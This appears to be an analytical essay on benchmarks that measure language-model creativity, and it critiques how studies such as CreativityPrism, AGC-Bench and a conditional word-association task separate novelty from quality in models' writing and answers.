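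CreativityPrism, a framework by Hou and colleagues, attempts to measure quality, novelty and diversity separately. They gave 17 models eight tasks, including the Alternate Uses Task, the TTCW, five-sentence stories, programming problems and mathematics problems, and calculated 17 scores across these three categories.

Five of the tasks need a model judge. To check those judges, Hou and colleagues first measured how well three people agreed on a sample of answers, and kept a score only if kappa was at least 0.4. This removed originality from the Torrance-style questions, but not fluency, flexibility or elaboration.

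The second step was the Alternative Annotator Test. The researchers set aside each of the three people in turn and compared both that person and the judge with the other two. The judge passed if, in more than half of these comparisons, it matched the other two about as well as the person set aside did, with some allowance for error.

For the TTCW, the study reused the experts' answers from 2023 and kept only five of the 14 questions: the three on originality, the one on perspective and the one on endings. Eight others had a kappa below 0.4. The subtext question had a kappa of 0.66, so it was presumably dropped because the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, failed to match the experts on it.

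These checks were lenient. The published kappas cover all 48 stories, and including the ones from *The New Yorker* made agreement easier. The researchers compared the judge with the experts only on the 36 machine stories, and on those five questions the experts answered yes about 14% of the time. A judge that always answered no would have agreed with any one expert about 86% of the time, so it might well have passed.

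Each model wrote 12 stories from the *New Yorker* plots. The table shows how many of those stories passed each question for seven of the models, all from 2024 or early 2025.

| Model | Ending | Perspective | Theme | Thought | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
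| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The judge rated 12 of DeepSeek-V3's endings as good but only one of its stories as having an original theme, so ending a story well and having a new idea are evidently different skills for this model. Across all 17 models, however, the pass rate for endings correlates at about 0.83 with the average pass rate for the three originality questions, so ranking the models by either measure would give much the same order.

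Hou and colleagues emphasise how little their scores have in common. Pairs of scores from the same domain, such as creative writing, had an average correlation of 0.49, and pairs from different domains averaged 0.34. Novelty scores correlated least with one another. One measured how far the meaning shifts between neighbouring sentences of a story, another measured the share of techniques in a computer program that no human solution used, and the two had a correlation of −0.25.

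A novelty score always needs something to compare with, and each task uses a different comparison. The programming score has an acknowledged flaw. A program that doesn't work is unlike any human solution, so nonsense can get full marks for novelty. The mathematics score avoids this by checking that a solution is correct before counting it as new.

One study of 17 models concludes that doing well on one dimension rarely carries over to the others, but its average scores for quality and novelty correlate at about 0.88 across the models. Much of that correlation comes from the gap between the seven large models and the ten smaller open ones. Among the smaller ones alone, it is only about 0.34. Individual novelty scores are noisy and measure different things, while an average also reflects what they share, including general ability.

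In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion using 83 models and 67 text datasets. They averaged each model's results within six domains, such as storytelling and humour, and found that a single hidden score per model, chosen to best fit all six averages, accounted for 81.5% of the variation. They call it a general creativity factor, by analogy with general intelligence.

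The models' overall results correlated at 0.55 with a reasoning test and at 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, an exam of knowledge and reasoning. The factor remained after Beaty and colleagues controlled for the reasoning score. But the six averages mix measures of novelty and quality, so the factor could just as easily be the overall quality of a model's output.

As evidence that they were measuring creativity, the researchers report that telling models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" raised scores about four times as much as switching on step-by-step reasoning did. That experiment used five other tasks, scored only for novelty and diversity. It shows that the instruction makes answers more unusual, but not what the factor behind the 67 datasets is.

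### Scoring novelty only when the answer fits

The mathematics score in CreativityPrism counts novelty only after a check on quality. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle apply the same idea to the Divergent Association Task. The task needed a check because, when they scored it with a newer method of computing semantic distance, no model they tested beat a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary.

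Their conditional version adds a cue word. The model must name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible but still associated with the cue. A program then scores the list for novelty, exactly as in the original task, and also for relevance:

relevance = 100 × (1 + average similarity between each word and the cue)

A relevance score of 100 means the words are unrelated to the cue. In the invented example below, the cue is *rock* and each answer has only three words.

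| Answer | Relevance | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| stone, boulder, pebble | 170 | 30 |
| stone, guitar, cradle | 147 | 87 |
| kettle, orchid, tax | 105 | 95 |

Random words score highest on novelty alone. The researchers therefore require a model's answers to be significantly more relevant, on average over 539 cues, than random lists of nouns. A model that passes this check is scored by its average novelty. The check separates creativity from noise by excluding a program that outputs random words.

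All 15 models passed, so the ranking depended entirely on novelty. Smaller models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, generally gave more novel answers, and larger ones, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3 Opus, gave more relevant ones. No model came first on both. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and safe makes them more predictable. Raising the randomness setting had little effect on the novelty of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro but increased that of several smaller models considerably. This fits their explanation, though they point out that the two groups also differ in size and training data.

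The check is easy to pass because it applies to a model's average, not to each word. An answer of *stone*, *kettle* and *orchid* would have a relevance of about 127 and a novelty of 95. A model that always gave answers like that would pass comfortably and outscore one that answered *stone*, *guitar* and *cradle*. Some of the smaller models' lead may therefore come from words that hardly fit the cue.

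The researchers also collected 99 lists from 11 people to see how people balance relevance and novelty. When two people answered the same cue, their lists agreed somewhat in relevance (0.34, where 0 is chance) but not in novelty (−0.03). These are too few lists to be a good standard for models, but they suggest that how far people stray from a cue depends largely on personal habit.

Adding the cue didn't make the test a better predictor of writing. The original task predicted all three of Schapiro and colleagues' writing benchmarks, but the cue-word scores had correlations of 0.00, 0.04 and 0.29 with them, none significant. The relevance score alone did better, correlating significantly with Chatbot Arena (0.50) and EQ-Bench (0.42).

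Tutone and colleagues found that readers tended to give lower creativity marks to stories whose content varied more in meaning. They suggest that stories are weaker when they introduce distinct ideas without connecting them.

### Which ratings go together

Modarres and colleagues (2026) studied individual Persian texts instead of whole models. Five graduate students rated 200 short literary texts, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5, on six qualities. The three strongest correlations were between the ratings for originality, creativity and attractiveness.

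| Pair of ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Originality and creativity | 0.58 |
| Creativity and attractiveness | 0.57 |
| Originality and attractiveness | 0.56 |
| Fluency and elaboration | 0.48 |
| Emotion and attractiveness | 0.43 |
| Emotion and elaboration | 0.42 |
| Creativity and emotion | 0.33 |
| Creativity and fluency | 0.29 |
| Creativity and elaboration | 0.25 |

The raters' judgments of creativity were as closely related to how attractive a text was as to how new it was. The standard definition of creativity predicts this if attractiveness stands for value. It also fits the raters' instructions, which described a fully creative text as surprising and "meaningful, vivid, or insightful".

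The three top correlations are suspiciously high, though. When two sets of marks have independent errors, their correlation shouldn't be much higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The reliability of the raters' average was 0.40 for originality and 0.49 for creativity, which gives a limit of about 0.44, well below 0.58. The limit is only rough, because differences in how strictly the raters mark also lower these reliabilities.

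The most likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent. The same five people gave all six marks, and a rater who liked a text may have given it higher marks on everything. If different people rated each quality, this effect would disappear, and the correlations between originality, creativity and attractiveness would probably fall.

Sathya and colleagues tried to produce stories that were strong on one quality and weak on the others. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 12 stories of about 400 words in four tones. Each tone was meant to maximise one quality: surreal for novelty, witty for technical value, melancholic for emotional effect and clinical for adherence to the prompt. The table shows readers' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

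| Tone | Novelty | Technical value |
|---|---|---|
| Surreal | 5.29 | 4.34 |
| Witty | 4.70 | 4.93 |
| Melancholic | 4.59 | 5.15 |
| Clinical | 4.46 | 4.34 |

The surreal stories were the most novel and tied for the lowest technical value, so a writer can raise novelty without raising technical value. The prompts worked less well for value, and the melancholic stories scored higher on it than the witty ones.

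When the readers gave their final ratings of overall creativity, after the detailed questions, technical value still had more weight (37%) than novelty (27%) or emotional effect (22%). These weights come from only 115 readers and are imprecise. They also depend on the definition of technical value, which here included whether the story was engaging, logical and pleasing to read.

Creativity and enjoyment were easier to tell apart. Empathy with the characters was the strongest influence on enjoyment, at 20.8%, and had almost no influence on creativity. Fresh vocabulary had a weight of 17.6% for creativity and 4.5% for enjoyment. Readers therefore don't call a story creative just because they liked it, even if they partly mean that it is well made.

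### Ways of keeping them apart

A researcher can hold part of quality constant. In 2023, Chakrabarty and colleagues used the same plot and length within each set of stories, so that neither could raise a story's score. However, this also excludes plot invention, which might involve a good deal of creativity, and some stories can still be better told than others.

Another approach is to reward originality and technical quality separately. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes experiments that gave people an incentive for one or the other when they wrote stories. A model judge, GPT-6 Luna, then marked the stories' technical quality, with up to four points each for organisation and technique. This lets the researchers check whether stories that differ more from one another are also less well made. The design still relies on the judge, whose marks the researchers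 compared with one human reader's on 40 stories.

CS4, a 2024 benchmark by Atmakuru and colleagues, varies the number of constraints in a story prompt. A model asked to write about a lighthouse keeper could produce a good story by retelling one from its training data. If the prompt also requires a left-handed keeper, a lamp that fails on a Tuesday and 20 other details, hardly any existing story will fit, so the model has to invent more of the story. A steep fall in quality as constraints are added suggests that the model was relying on familiar material. But it might also mean that the model loses track of long instructions, and enough constraints would make anyone's story worse. Comparing the fall with that of human writers given the same prompts would make it easier to interpret.

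Schapiro and colleagues' specificity measure statistically removes general capability to show whether a test predicts something beyond the tendency of strong models to write better. But they measure capability with an exam of knowledge and reasoning, which doesn't predict style, pacing or originality. A test with high specificity could therefore be measuring good prose rather than originality.

As a more direct safeguard, Amabile's consensual assessment has judges rate technical skill and aesthetic appeal as well as creativity, and the researcher checks that the creativity ratings are distinct from the other two. The TTCW trial had no such check, because the experts never rated the stories for creativity as a whole. In the Persian study, creativity was clearly distinct from fluency and elaboration, but much less so from attractiveness.

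Amabile's safeguard seems the most useful of these for stories, because it tests how the judges use the word "creative". It would be stronger if one panel rated creativity and another rated skill.

### The argument that they are inseparable

All these designs assume that newness and quality are different properties, which may not be true in literature. The *New Yorker* story set in a synagogue runs words together as "sonhisownflesh" to imitate a rabbi's monotonous drone. "He spoke in a monotone" would have been both more ordinary and worse. The run-together word is both new and good because it lets the reader hear the drone. A novelty score that ignored how well the word works would measure only how odd it is.

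*Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) similarly argues that creativity in models requires quality, which depends partly on general abilities such as reasoning and following instructions. Removing every effect of those abilities from an analysis would therefore remove part of creativity too. The researchers propose measuring how well models do on rare kinds of prompts and answers, but they accept that their experiments don't separate this performance from general capability.

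The argument is convincing for a single phrase, but weaker for whole stories. Well-written but unoriginal text is common, and readers can recognise it. In the 2025 imitation experiment, trained readers preferred the writing of models retrained on an author's books 58% of the time, although the models were only imitating that author. The surreal stories, by contrast, were novel but not very good.

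The argument gives a good reason not to subtract quality from creativity and treat the remainder as the creative part. Reporting novelty and quality scores side by side avoids that mistake and lets readers see when a story scores well on only one.

One experiment would show whether "creative" means anything to readers beyond "good". A first panel rates many stories for quality, and the researcher pairs stories with equal ratings. A second panel, which hasn't seen the ratings, picks the more creative story in each pair. If two readers on that panel agreed on 70 of 100 pairs, with 50 expected by chance, their kappa would be 0.4, and they would be responding to something the quality ratings had missed. If they agreed on about 50, the creativity question would have added nothing.
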